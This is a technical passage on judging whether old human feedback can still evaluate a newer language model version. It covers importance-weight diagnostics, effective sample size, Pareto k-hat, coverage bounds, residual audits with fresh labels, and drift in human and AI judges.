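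Pan found three other errors. A script dropped the random seed for the truncated-weights runs, so three supposedly different runs used the data in the same order. Two versions of SAN used a different formula from the one in his draft. The most damaging error was in a separate trainer meant to use responses 32 updates old. While its queue filled, it used the same 48 responses for the first 33 updates. With this error, truncated weighting later collapsed to a score of zero. After the fix, which gave every update new responses, it reached 67–68% accuracy. SAN kept an advantage in this corrected test, reaching 75–77%.

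These errors were hard to notice because the usual logs looked normal. Pan recommends logging the ratio to the recorded probabilities, counting the distinct batches used, and checking each loss against its formula on a fixed input.

### Old responses and hard prompts

A developer can avoid extreme ratios by discarding the oldest responses, but this may change which prompts remain. Difficult problems tend to need longer answers, which take longer to generate, so the model has changed more by the time they are finished. If the model is updated once while an easy answer is being generated and six times during a hard one, discarding responses that span more than four updates removes every hard problem.

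Li and colleagues found signs that discarding older responses disproportionately removes harder problems. In a test with a fixed policy, prompts with lower accuracy tended to have older responses. When the team discarded responses by age during training, the average training score was higher than with fresh responses, but accuracy on the single-turn mathematics benchmarks was lower (39.2% compared with 41.1%). The higher training score may therefore partly reflect easier problems.

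PACE separates the time a response takes to generate from the time it waits to be used. Waiting time always counts against a response, but generation time counts less if the updated model gives the text already written about the same probability as it did before the update. PACE raised accuracy to 41.3%, and training steps took 28 seconds instead of 97 with fresh responses.

Human feedback could have a similar bias. If specialists need weeks to judge answers to medical or legal questions, those answers will be older by the time the feedback arrives than answers from casual chat. A company that discards all data from before a certain date should check what kinds of prompt it is losing.

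### Old responses and old scores

The update on a stored response has three factors:

weight × advantage × ∇ log π(y | x)

The weight accounts for version 1 having written the response, but it can't correct errors in the score. If the scores came from the earlier reward model that adds points for every word, version 3 would learn to write answers that are too long even with perfect weights, because the update would be accurate for the wrong goal.

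The experiments above avoid this problem because they score responses automatically, mostly against an answer key. A correct solution stays correct whichever model wrote it. A person's judgment of a stored response also stays valid if standards haven't changed, so training directly on the judged responses avoids the reward model's errors on new text. But those judgments don't cover the kinds of response that only version 3 writes.

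The gap between the model that wrote the responses and the model being trained also differs. In the M2PO experiments, the responses stayed about 256 updates old because the model kept writing new ones. The system still had to score each one, so using old responses reduced only the waiting time. The company's 10,000 judgments are a fixed set, so they fall further behind with every update. They may already be several versions old when training starts, and the base model or system prompt may have changed since they were collected. TOPR's single pass over a fixed set of answers is closer to the company's situation, but the model being trained had written those answers itself just before training began.

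## Warning signs in the weights

The company can check its importance weights for signs that version 3 has moved too far from version 1. The checks require version 1's probabilities for the old responses, and some also require responses from version 3, but none require new human feedback. The company should start with the raw weights, because normalizing, clipping or smoothing them can hide a problem without solving it.

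### Effective sample size

The effective sample size (ESS) of a set of weights is

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size (ESS) equals n, the number of old judgments, when all the weights are equal, and 1 when a single judgment has all the weight. Landesberg and Narayan recommend an ESS of at least 30% of n, which by this measure keeps the variance within about 3.3 times that of n fresh judgments. Li sets the same warning level in the verl documentation. The absolute number matters too. About 1,070 fresh judgments can measure a win rate to within 3 percentage points, so for a company with 10,000 old judgments, an ESS of 11%, or 1,100, could be enough.

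The formula is only an approximation. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) explains that the true ESS compares the variance of two estimates, so it depends on the judgments as well as the weights. The usual derivation, which goes back to a 1992 report by Kong, drops a term that may not be small, and this makes the judgments cancel. This is why the formula's figure of 1,850 in the example with responses A, B and C was too low for the self-normalized estimate and too high for the plain one.

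The ESS also doesn't depend on what the company wants to measure. If versions 1 and 3 are identical, every weight is 1 and the ESS is 10,000. But a fault that affects one response in 5,000 will appear only about twice in the data, too rarely to estimate its rate.

The more dangerous error occurs when the largest weights are too rare to appear in the sample. With normal log weights and a KL divergence of 3 nats, the earlier formula gives 10,000 judgments an ESS of about 25, but the ESS calculated from an actual sample is typically about 100. In a test by Elvira and colleagues with two normal distributions, the ESS calculated from the sample was higher than the true ESS whenever the means differed, and the gap grew as the means moved apart.

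The same thing happens on a small scale in the A, B, C example. Twenty old responses with 14 As, 5 Bs and one C have an ESS of 3.7. With 15 As, 5 Bs and no C, the ESS is 12.6. The second dataset looks much better, although it contains no judgment of C, which version 3 gives half the time.

Training software often reports the ESS of single tokens, which can be much higher than that of whole responses. In the earlier example, the ESS was 5% for whole responses of 300 tokens and 99% for single tokens.

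### The mean weight

The raw weights should average 1, because the average of π/π₀ over the old policy's responses is the sum of the new policy's probabilities. In the two small datasets above, the mean weight is 1.00 when the data include one C and 0.51 when they don't. The low mean therefore shows that something is missing from the second dataset, even though the missing C makes its ESS look better.

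In the earlier case where half of version 3's responses are of a type that version 1 hardly ever produced, the old judgments probably cover no responses of that type. If the two versions otherwise behave alike, every old response has a weight of 0.5. The ESS is then 100% and no weight stands out, so the mean of 0.5 is the only sign of trouble in the weights. Self-normalization removes that sign by rescaling the weights so that their mean is 1.

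Li warns when the mean is below 0.5 or above 2. A company with many judgments can use a stricter limit, because the standard error of the mean is

√((average squared weight − 1) / n)

This is 0.021 for 10,000 judgments in the A, B, C example, so a mean outside roughly 0.96 to 1.04 would need explaining. A low mean suggests missing responses or, as Chatterjee and Diaconis showed, too few samples for the divergence. A high mean can come from a few overrepresented responses or from wrong probabilities. A mean near 1 is weaker evidence that the data is sound, because if the data lacks 2% of version 3's responses, the mean drops only to 0.98, even if those include its worst answers.

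### The largest weights

The simplest check for extreme weights is the largest weight's share of the total. The ESS can't exceed 1 divided by the square of this share, so if one judgment has 10% of the weight, the ESS is at most 100. Landesberg and Narayan recommend reporting the share but set no limit. The company can also read the record with the largest weight, since a strange record is often a sign of a software error.

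The tail index describes how quickly large weights become rare. The Hill estimate of it uses the k largest weights, from W₁ down to Wₖ:

1/α = (1/k) · Σ log(Wⱼ / Wₖ)

For weights of 80, 40, 20, 15 and 10, the average log ratio is 0.91 and the index α is 1.1. An index below 2 indicates infinite variance, and one below 1 an infinite mean. In practice the estimate uses perhaps the top 1–5% of weights. Landesberg and Narayan attach a warning to results with an index between 1 and 2, and advise against basing any decision only on old data when the index is below 1.

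True importance weights can't have an infinite mean, because their mean is at most 1. If the estimated tail index is below 1, which would imply an infinite mean, either the probabilities are wrong or the sample is too small to show the real tail. Weights whose logs are normally distributed always have a finite variance, yet by a rough calculation their estimated index falls below 2 at a KL divergence of about 1 nat and below 1 at 3 to 4 nats. These low estimates are still a useful warning because, according to the software guide *Pareto-khat diagnostics*, a finite sample can behave as if the variance were infinite even when it is provably finite.

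Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling*, use a more careful version of the same idea. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. The number of weights in the fit is the smaller of n/5 and 3√n, or 300 for the company's 10,000 records. The distribution's shape parameter, called k̂ when estimated, is roughly 1/α:

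- Below 1/3, ordinary importance weighting was very stable in their tests.
- Below 1/2, the variance is finite, but the error of plain weighting grows as k̂ approaches 1/2.
- From 1/2 to about 0.7, the variance is infinite, but estimates are still usable if the fitted distribution replaces the largest weights with smoother values.
- Above 0.7, estimates converge too slowly to be practical and their reported errors are unreliable.

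The limit of 0.7 is too generous for small samples. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) gives a later rule, in which k̂ must be below

min(1 − 1/log₁₀(n), 0.7)

According to *Diagnostics for Pareto smoothed importance sampling (PSIS)*, a manual page for the statistical package loo, the ESS of the smoothed weights is too optimistic when k̂ is above a certain limit. The limit rises with the number of judgments, from 0.5 for 100 to 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,200. The company should therefore calculate k̂ before it relies on the ESS.

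These limits come from work on Bayesian statistics, where drawing another thousand samples usually takes little computation. For normal log weights and 10,000 judgments, k̂ reaches 0.7 between 2 and 3 nats, by which point the judgments are worth no more than about 180 fresh ones. So the 0.7 rule can accept weights that are far too uneven for the company's purposes. k̂ also describes only the weights in the sample, so in the case where every weight is 0.5, there is no tail to measure.

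### KL divergence

The KL divergence can reveal responses that are missing from the old data if the company calculates it on version 3's responses. In the case where every old response has a weight of 0.5, half of version 3's responses also have a weight of 0.5 and the other half have a weight of 50,000. The KL divergence is the average log weight of these responses, 5.1 nats. Averaging log(π₀/π) over the old responses gives only 0.7 nats, because they include none of the new type.

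If the log weights are normally distributed, an ESS of 30% corresponds to a divergence of 0.6 nats per response for single judgments and 0.3 for preference pairs. For a 300-token response, 0.6 nats is 0.002 nats per token. Li's warning level is an average of 0.1 nats per token, measured on old responses, which adds up to 30 nats over 300 tokens. That level may suit training with clipped token ratios, but evaluation needs a far stricter one.

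Divergence can be spread across responses in different ways, so two policies with the same divergence can have very different largest weights, as the example of best-of-16 sampling showed.

### The identical copy

The company can test the probabilities by running the stored responses through version 1 twice and dividing one set of probabilities by the other. Every weight should be 1, so any other value is a measurement error.

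When Landesberg and Narayan tested an unchanged Llama model, they found an ESS of 26% and a tail index of 1.08. If the errors in the log weights had been normally distributed, an ESS of 26% would have come with an index of 2 or more, so a few responses must have had much larger errors than the rest.

They propose two further checks on any service that supplies probabilities. Repeating a request should give the same log-probability to within 10⁻⁷, and the log-probability of the prompt and response together should equal the log-probability of the prompt plus that of the response given the prompt.

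The copy test can't detect an error that both sets of probabilities share. If version 1 generated its responses at a temperature of 0.7 and the company recomputes both sets at a temperature of 1, the error cancels and every weight is still 1. This could have happened in Landesberg and Narayan's study. All their policies ran at 0.7, and they argue that the probabilities the service returned were exact because it didn't truncate. That holds only if the service also applied the temperature to those probabilities. Comparing recomputed probabilities with ones recorded during generation can reveal this kind of error.

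### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation*, published in December 2025 and revised in January 2026, is the most detailed test of how useful these diagnostics are for open-ended chat. Landesberg and Narayan expected repairing the weights to make old responses usable. The repaired weights did extremely well on the diagnostics, but estimates based on them ranked the policies no better than chance.

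They took 5,000 opening messages in English from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 for which they could compute every probability. Five policies answered each one:

- Llama 3.3 70B with an ordinary system prompt, as the old policy
- an identical copy with a different random seed
- the same model with a modified system prompt
- the larger Llama 3.1 405B
- Llama 3.3 70B with instructions to confuse and mislead the user

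GPT-5 and a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, each scored every response from 0 to 100, with GPT-5 standing in for human judges. To calibrate GPT-4.1 nano's scores, the team used some of GPT-5's scores to learn the average GPT-5 score for each GPT-4.1 nano score. Some of the estimators also adjusted for response length, because automatic judges tend to favor long answers.

The team compared 13 estimators at five sample sizes, from 500 prompts to about 5,000, with GPT-5's scores available for 5% to 100% of them. It ran each combination 50 times, for 16,250 runs in all. The table shows how often the main estimators put two policies in the right order, and their typical error on a scale from 0 to 1. The unhelpful policy is included in the rankings but not in the errors.

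| Estimator | Pairs in the right order | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap scores of new responses, uncalibrated | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Cheap scores of new responses, calibrated | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| The same, adjusted for length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Self-normalized weights | 38.3% | 0.160 |
| Stabilized weights | 47.1% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilized weights, adjusted for length | 94.1% | 0.026 |

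Guessing would get 50% of the pairs right. Five policies make ten pairs, four of which include the unhelpful policy. A method that recognized only that policy and guessed on the other six pairs would score 70%. The stabilized weights scored 47%, so they did not reliably identify even the unhelpful policy, a model instructed to mislead people.

New responses affected the ranking much more than calibration did. The uncalibrated cheap scores ordered 91% of pairs correctly, though their values were too inaccurate to report. The doubly robust estimators did well only when stabilization had made their weighted correction small.

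The weights themselves looked like this:

| New policy | Raw ESS | Stabilized ESS | Raw tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.08 |
| Modified system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 0.56 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 0.32 |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 0.13 |

Before stabilization, every effective sample size (ESS) was below the 30% limit and three of the four tail indexes were below 1, so anyone who had checked the weights would have stopped there. After stabilization, every ESS was above 80% and every tail index was above 10.

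### Coverage and the bound on the standard error

Landesberg and Narayan blame poor coverage for this failure, along with unreliable probabilities. They measure coverage as follows:

1. Compute the average surprisal per token of the new policy's own responses, which is −log of each token's probability averaged over the response.
2. Find the level that 90% of these responses fall below, and call any response below it typical of the new policy.
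3. Run the old responses through the new model and count the share that are typical in this sense.

This share is the target-typicality coverage, or TTC. If it is below 0.7, they advise against evaluating a policy from old responses alone.

The theory behind it is a lower bound on the standard error. Let T be a set of responses, α the new policy's probability of giving one of them, and β the old policy's. Then

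standard error ≥ (σ / √n) · (α / √β) · √(1 + χ²)

Each response in T has a standard deviation across repeated judgments, and σ is the smallest of these. The term χ² is zero if the two policies divide their probability within T in the same proportions, and it grows as the proportions diverge. The proof keeps only the part of the variance that comes from noisy judgments of responses in T. That part is at least σ² times the average of w², with w² counted as zero for responses outside T. This average equals (α²/β)(1 + χ²).

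In the A, B, C example, let T contain only C. Then α is 0.5 and β is 0.05. People approve C 90% of the time, so σ is 0.3. With 10,000 judgments, the bound is 0.0067. A doubly robust estimator with a perfect reward model has a standard error of 0.0074, which is close to the bound.

A simulation with exact probabilities supports the idea that coverage shrinks as responses get longer. For medium and large policy changes, the TTC fell from above 0.8 at 25 tokens to below 0.01 at 400. The error of importance weighting grew from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the direct method's error stayed at about 0.01. The simulated outcome depended only on the first token, so the weights of all later tokens just added noise.

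#### Coverage explains little of the inflation

For the larger Llama model, the TTC was 19% and the reported inflation of the standard error was 23.8 times. But α is 0.9 by definition, so the coverage term is only 0.9/√0.19, or about 2. The remaining factor of about 12 must come from χ², the mismatch among responses that count as covered. The same division for the other policies gives:

| New policy | TTC | Factor from coverage | Factor from mismatch | Reported factor |
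|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 79.6% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Modified system prompt | 49.4% | 1.3 | 47 | 60.5 |
| Unhelpful | 25.6% | 1.8 | 21 | 37.6 |
| Larger model | 19.0% | 2.1 | 12 | 23.8 |

Among the three policies that really differed from the old one, the one with the best coverage (the highest TTC) had the worst inflation, so a higher TTC does not guarantee a more precise estimate.

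The reported factors are also uncertain. By the bound's algebra, the factor can't exceed 1/√(ESS/n), which is 12 for the larger model, 13 for the modified prompt and 16 for the unhelpful policy. All three reported factors are higher, probably because a handful of extreme weights determine both the factor and the ESS, so neither is a reliable estimate.

The TTC misses mismatch because it averages surprisal over tokens. Suppose version 3 would begin an old 100-token refusal only once in a million responses, but the rest is predictable once the refusal has begun. The first token has a surprisal of 13.8 nats and each of the others perhaps 0.1, so the average is only 0.24. The TTC may well count the refusal as typical of version 3, even though version 3 would almost never write it.

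The limit of 0.7 doesn't follow from the coverage term either. At a TTC of 0.7, that term has increased by only 8%, to 1.08. Landesberg and Narayan chose the limit for detecting differences of 0.02 in studies of about 5,000 prompts. In their data, any limit between 0.50 and 0.79 would have separated the copy from the other policies equally well. Even the copy fell short of the 0.90 that an unchanged policy should reach, which again suggests errors in the probabilities.

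The bound also doesn't fully explain why the stabilized weights failed. It applies to exact importance weights, whereas stabilization can make the standard error small by introducing bias. The bound is also zero if the judge always gives the same response the same score. The weighted estimators used calibrated scores from GPT-4.1 nano at a temperature of 0, which should hardly vary. Human judges disagree about the same response, so the bound is more informative for human feedback.

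### Whether stabilized weights still describe the new policy

A simpler explanation is that stabilization pushed the weights towards 1, so the estimate mostly reflected the old policy. The method replaces each raw weight with a value that depends only on the cheap judge's score. It fits one curve that rises with the score and one that falls, and can add a constant weight of 1 as a third candidate. It then mixes the candidates to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the variance of the mixed weights is above 1, the method shrinks them towards 1 to bring it down to 1. This last step alone guarantees an ESS of at least 50%, whatever the raw weights were.

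A high ESS limits how far any weighted average can be from the unweighted one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

|weighted average − unweighted average| ≤ (standard deviation of the scores) · √(n/ESS − 1)

At an ESS of 95%, the estimate can't differ from the old policy's average by more than 0.23 standard deviations of the scores. For the unhelpful policy, the stabilized ESS is 84.6%, which raises the limit to 0.43 standard deviations. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.75, about the value of the ordinary policies, have a standard deviation of at most 0.43, so the stabilized estimate for the unhelpful policy can't be lower than about 0.56. Landesberg and Narayan put that policy's value at about 0.48, so an ESS this high proves that the weights were wrong.

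The results for the other policies also fit this explanation. They all had similar true values, so an estimator that gave each of them the old policy's average would have a small typical error but would order them no better than chance. The stabilized weights had an error of 0.025 and ordered 47% of pairs correctly.

Score-based weights near 1 are correct when two policies receive nearly the same distribution of scores, even if the policies never write the same text. This may be true of the larger model and the modified prompt. But for those two policies the method estimated its curves from raw weights with an effective sample size of about 30 to 35 responses, so it was unlikely to detect any real difference.

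A company can test its stabilized estimate by setting all the weights to 1 and rerunning the estimator. If the result barely changes, the estimate mainly measures version 1.

### The order of the checks

The checks on the probabilities come first, because wrong probabilities make every later figure meaningless. The ESS comes after k̂, because k̂ shows whether the ESS can be trusted.

| Check on the raw weights | Sign of failure | What a failure rules out |
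|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical copy of version 1 | Weights that differ noticeably from 1 | Any estimate that uses whole-response weights, including doubly robust corrections |
| 2. Mean weight, before normalizing | More than about two standard errors from 1, and certainly outside 0.5 to 2 | Reporting a value or win rate for version 3, even after self-normalization |
| 3. KL divergence on version 3's responses | Above about 0.6 nats per response, or 0.3 for pairs | Expecting old judgments to be worth even 30% as much as fresh ones, unless the weights have a known limit |
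| 4. Largest share and k̂ | k̂ above 0.7, or above the lower limit for small samples | Relying on the reported standard error or ESS |
| 5. ESS | Fewer judgments than the decision needs | That decision, though perhaps not a cruder one |
| 6. TTC | Below 0.7 | Evaluation from old responses alone, as a cautious rule of thumb |

Weights are worth stabilizing only if they pass the first two checks, and the company should then report the ESS from before stabilization. If any step fails, the company can still train with clipped token ratios, which has looser requirements. It can also use the direct method, but only an audit with new judgments can show whether the reward model scores version 3 correctly.

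## Checks that use newly collected judgments

Importance weights depend only on the two models' token probabilities, not on how people judge the responses, so they can't show whether the old reward model scores version 3's responses correctly. In Landesberg and Narayan's study, where GPT-5 provided the labels, the raw weights looked about equally bad for the larger model, the modified system prompt and the unhelpful policy. But the cheap judge's calibrated scores were badly wrong on average only for the unhelpful policy.

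A few judgments of version 3's own responses can reveal such an error. In the example with responses A, B and C, a set of 20 old judgments has a 36% chance of containing no C. Version 3 gives C half the time, so a set of 20 fresh judgments has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing no C.

### The residual audit

Landesberg and Narayan propose the following test:

1. Use the old judgments to fit a map f from the reward model's score to the average human judgment.
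2. Draw a random sample of version 3's responses and have people judge them.
3. For each response, subtract f(score) from the human judgment. The difference is the residual.
4. Test whether the mean residual is zero by dividing it by its standard error, s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the residuals.

Averaged over all of version 3's responses, the residual is exactly the error of the direct method:

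true value − average of f(score) = average of [human judgment − f(score)]

If the test finds no error, the company can keep using the map. Otherwise, the company should refit the map with judgments of version 3 or not report a value.

They suggest 50 to 200 labels for each new policy. In their own test, the identical copy, the modified prompt and the larger model all passed. The unhelpful policy failed with a mean residual of −0.31, so the calibrated scores overestimated it by 0.31 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. It still ranked last, so the error did not change the ranking.

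If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.2, fewer than ten labels would usually be enough to find an error as large as 0.31. Nobody had trained these policies against the cheap judge, so the result doesn't show how well the audit works after overoptimization. In a separate experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded programs it had written, with unit tests as the standard, and the error was smaller, with a mean residual of −0.065.

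An audit can fail even when the reward model is as accurate as before, because the map also depends on how good version 1's responses were. Suppose a judge labels good and bad responses correctly 80% of the time, and half of version 1's responses are good. A response then has an 80% chance of being good if the verdict is favorable and a 20% chance if it is unfavorable. If 70% of version 3's responses are good, 62% get a favorable verdict, and the map estimates that 0.62 × 0.8 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 57% are good, which is 13 points too low. Landesberg and Narayan measured a similar effect on preference pairs from Chatbot Arena. Their estimate was off by 0.14 when the share of wins in the calibration data was 30% or 70% instead of the true 51%. The three policies that passed their audit were all about as good as the old one, so this problem hardly arose.

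For preference pairs, the company can ask people to compare a response from version 3 with one from version 1, and record 1 if they prefer version 3's and 0 otherwise. The residual is this label minus the predicted probability, and its mean is the error in the predicted win rate. If both responses come from version 3 and are in random order, the mean residual is zero by symmetry, however bad the reward model is. For such pairs, the company should instead measure how often people prefer the response that the reward model scores higher.

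### Correcting the estimate

The same labels can correct the estimate. With N scored responses from version 3, of which people judged a random n, the corrected value is

V̂ = (1/N) Σ f(scoreⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(scoreᵢ)]

where Yᵢ is the human judgment. In the A, B, C example, where the reward model underrates C by 0.4, the mean residual on fresh labels is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 on average. Adding it raises the direct method's estimate from 0.51 to the correct 0.71.

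Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. A model's predictions on many unlabeled cases provide most of the precision, and a small labeled sample is used to correct their average error. The estimator has the form of a doubly robust estimator with every weight equal to 1, because the judged responses already come from version 3, so the company needs no token probabilities. The estimate is unbiased even with a poor reward model, if the sample is random and the company did not fit the map on the labels used for the correction.

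The reward model helps more when it predicts individual judgments well. If it has scored many responses, the standard error is close to s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the residuals (the differences between human scores and the model's predictions) and n is the number of human labels. If human scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the residuals 0.2, 100 labels give the same precision as (0.3/0.2)² × 100 = 225 labels without a reward model. The gain is much smaller for preferences. A reward model that assigns a 70% probability to the response it favors, and is right 70% of the time, lowers the variance of a label only from 0.25 to 0.21, so 100 labels give the same precision as about 119 without it.

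Landesberg and Narayan use this correction routinely but advise against relying on it when a policy has failed the audit, because it corrects only the average. In their tests, 95% confidence intervals based on uncalibrated scores never contained the true value. About 95% of intervals contained it when they used calibration, the correction and an allowance for uncertainty in the map.

Another way to correct a judge is to measure its error rates once and apply them to every model. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, show how this fails when the errors depend on the kind of response. They cite an analysis of web agents in which three AI judges recognized 84–88% of the successes among the shortest runs but only 18–48% among the longest. In their partly simulated benchmark of four agents, fixed error rates gave a bias of up to 0.245 and never produced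 the correct ranking in 250 simulations. Correcting each agent's results with a random sample of its own runs kept the bias below 0.003.

Collecting more labels on other agents helped much less than auditing the agent's own runs. Ameur and colleagues divided the runs into 48 kinds and estimated the judge's errors separately for each. With 600 labels on other agents, the average error in an agent's estimated success rate was 0.188, and with 4,800 it was 0.077. Auditing a random 12% of the agent's own runs reduced it to about 0.02.

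If the company only wants to know which version is better, the judge's errors may not matter if their rates are the same for both versions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) proves that such errors shrink the measured difference but keep its sign, provided that the judge does better than chance. Unequal error rates can create a difference where there is none. Suppose 60% of each version's responses are good, and the judge labels 90% of the good ones correctly for both versions. If it also labels 90% of version 1's bad responses correctly but only 70% of version 3's, it will rate 58% of version 1's responses as good and 66% of version 3's. The company should therefore audit both versions before it trusts a comparison.

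### What an audit can detect

With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the smallest error that an audit finds 80% of the time is

(1.96 + 0.84) · s/√n

With 100 labels and a residual standard deviation of 0.2, the formula gives 0.056. Yes-or-no labels are noisier, with a standard deviation of up to 0.5. The last column of the table applies the same formula to a reward model's accuracy, assuming the company knows the old accuracy of 70% precisely.

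| Fresh labels | Mean error, s = 0.2 | Mean error, s = 0.5 | Fall in accuracy from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.079 | 0.20 | 18 points |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.14 | 13 points |
| 200 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 9 points |
| 400 | 0.028 | 0.07 | 6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.04 | 4 points |

About 75 new pairs would be enough to detect the 15-point drop between batches of Meta's static data. Detecting the 7-point effect of changing models in Razin and colleagues' experiment would take about 340 pairs. If the company measured the old accuracy on only 1,000 held-out pairs, the old accuracy is uncertain too, and the smallest fall that 400 new pairs can reveal is 7.6 points instead of 6.4.

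An audit that finds no error shows only that the error is probably small. With 100 labels and s = 0.2, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.039 on either side of the mean residual. If the release depends on a difference of 0.02, the company needs about 780 labels to detect an error of that size. Testing several versions also requires a stricter significance threshold. Landesberg and Narayan tested four policies at the 1.25% level each, which raises the smallest detectable error with 100 labels from 0.056 to 0.067.

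The company should decide in advance how many labels to collect. If it checks the result after every label and stops when the result looks decisive, it will too often find errors that aren't there. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits, recalculating the interval after each of up to 3,000 runs. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. Confidence sequences, which are intervals designed for repeated checks, did so in 99.5%, but they were wider.

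### Errors that cancel

The mean error can be zero even when individual errors are large. Suppose the reward model overestimates version 3's coding answers by 0.1 and underestimates its creative writing by 0.1. If the two are equally common, the average estimate is correct, but a version 4 trained on these scores would still learn the wrong things about both kinds of task.

Testing each group separately would reveal this. With 100 labels per group and s = 0.2, an error of 0.1 is five standard errors from zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest dividing the responses into ten groups by score. This could be especially useful before further training, because reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the highest scores. But with 200 labels, each group would have only 20, enough to detect errors of about 0.13 or more, or 0.16 after allowing for ten tests, so the company will usually have to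 choose a few groups in advance.

### Finding the cause of a failure

If the reward model agrees with people less often than it used to, the responses, the prompts or the judges may have changed. The company can separate these causes by having today's judges relabel some of the old pairs and also label version 3's responses to the same prompts. The accuracy figures below are invented for illustration.

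| Responses | Prompts | Labels | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | Old | Original | 70% |
| Version 1, same pairs | Old | Today's | 68% |
| Version 3 | Same as above | Today's | 61% |
| Version 3 | Recent | Today's | 60% |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. Here, changing the judges accounts for 2 points, changing the responses for 7 and changing the prompts for 1. With 400 pairs in each row, the difference between the second and third rows has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so only the 7-point fall is distinguishable from chance. The reward model must not have trained on the old pairs, or memorized labels will inflate the first figure. The judges should see old and new pairs mixed together, without being told which is which.

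The fall from 68% to 61% may come from the new response pairs rather than the reward model. Version 3's two responses may be closer in quality, and so harder for people to rank. A second judgment of each pair would show whether people also agree with one another less often on the new pairs.

#### Noise in repeated labels

When people judge the same responses again, many labels will change even if their standards haven't. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged 75 pairs of responses a second time and preferred the same response in only 68% of cases. Agreement was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If people depart from their usual choice at the same rate in both sessions and on every pair, 68% agreement means that rate is 20%. Even a perfect reward model would then match only 80% of single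 labels.

The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose 60 of 200 relabeled pairs change, 40 of them towards the shorter response and 20 towards the longer one. Random noise would produce about 30 of each. McNemar's test compares the two counts:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

A result this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, so judges probably like long answers less than they used to.

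*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical device in research papers, used hidden repeats in this way. Across 80 repeats, one annotator changed a label to "annoying" three times and from "annoying" four times, which suggests noise. The other annotator's share of "annoying" labels on recent papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labeled on different days. But only two of that annotator's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed from it, which is too few to show whether the annotator's standard had shifted.

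It also helps to ask judges for their reasons, since the same assessment can lead to different grades. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a study of AI judges, a judge based on Qwen cited 0.77 more defects per item after an update but gave more positive verdicts. The company should also include both clear-cut and close pairs in the sample, because a small random sample may lack variety. In the same study, 62% of random eight-item samples lacked the pairs of clean and flawed items needed for one of its checks.

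Preferences may change in only some respects. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) simulated this with ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people. After moderate drift, models that never updated chose worse responses than random selection did (0.480 compared with 0.537). The paper's method, which becomes less certain only where its predictions have been wrong, scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount all old data. If relabeling shows that people's taste in tone has changed but their view of factual errors has not, the company has reason to keep the old labels on factual questions.

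### Judges who become stricter

Evidence from Chatbot Arena suggests that ratings of single responses go out of date faster than comparisons. Users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. On average, 17.1% of votes said that both answers were bad, and for the same pair of models this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in each of fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

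The ranking was much more stable. In 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The rise also appeared among voters whom Chen and colleagues followed over time, so it didn't come only from a change in who was voting. Users wrote their own prompts, which could have become harder, but the rise remained after the team adjusted for language, content type and difficulty.

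This gives the company a reason to trust old preference pairs more than old approvals. If approval of the same responses fell at a similar rate, it would drop by about 10 points in six months. An audit with 200 approve-or-reject labels would then usually fail, even if version 3 were no different from version 1.

Fixed reference responses can remove much of this drift. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly change from other models' pairs and subtracted it from each model's trend, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. The company could do the same by keeping a set of version 1's responses and having people rate some of them in every new batch. Relabeling some old pairs is still worthwhile, because particular tastes may change even if comparisons between models stay stable.

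### Signals that need no new labels

Some cheaper signals can suggest when an audit is urgent.

#### Disagreement among reward models

The company can train several reward models on the old pairs and see where they disagree about version 3's responses. It should compare the models by the difference in score each gives to two responses to the same prompt, because, as Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, two models trained on preference pairs can give very different scores and still rank every response the same way.

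One study measured uncertainty with a single model that compares two responses and estimates how far the pair is from its training data. On two public benchmarks, the model's accuracy fell as this uncertainty rose. Uncertainty was also higher on these benchmarks than on data similar to the training set. Sending the most uncertain pairs to a stronger AI judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

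Other results are mixed. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tested ensembles and other methods on three preference datasets. Most picked out more reliable predictions than random selection did, but their performance varied between datasets. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods and found that none was consistently best and that the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. It did not test the methods while a policy was training.

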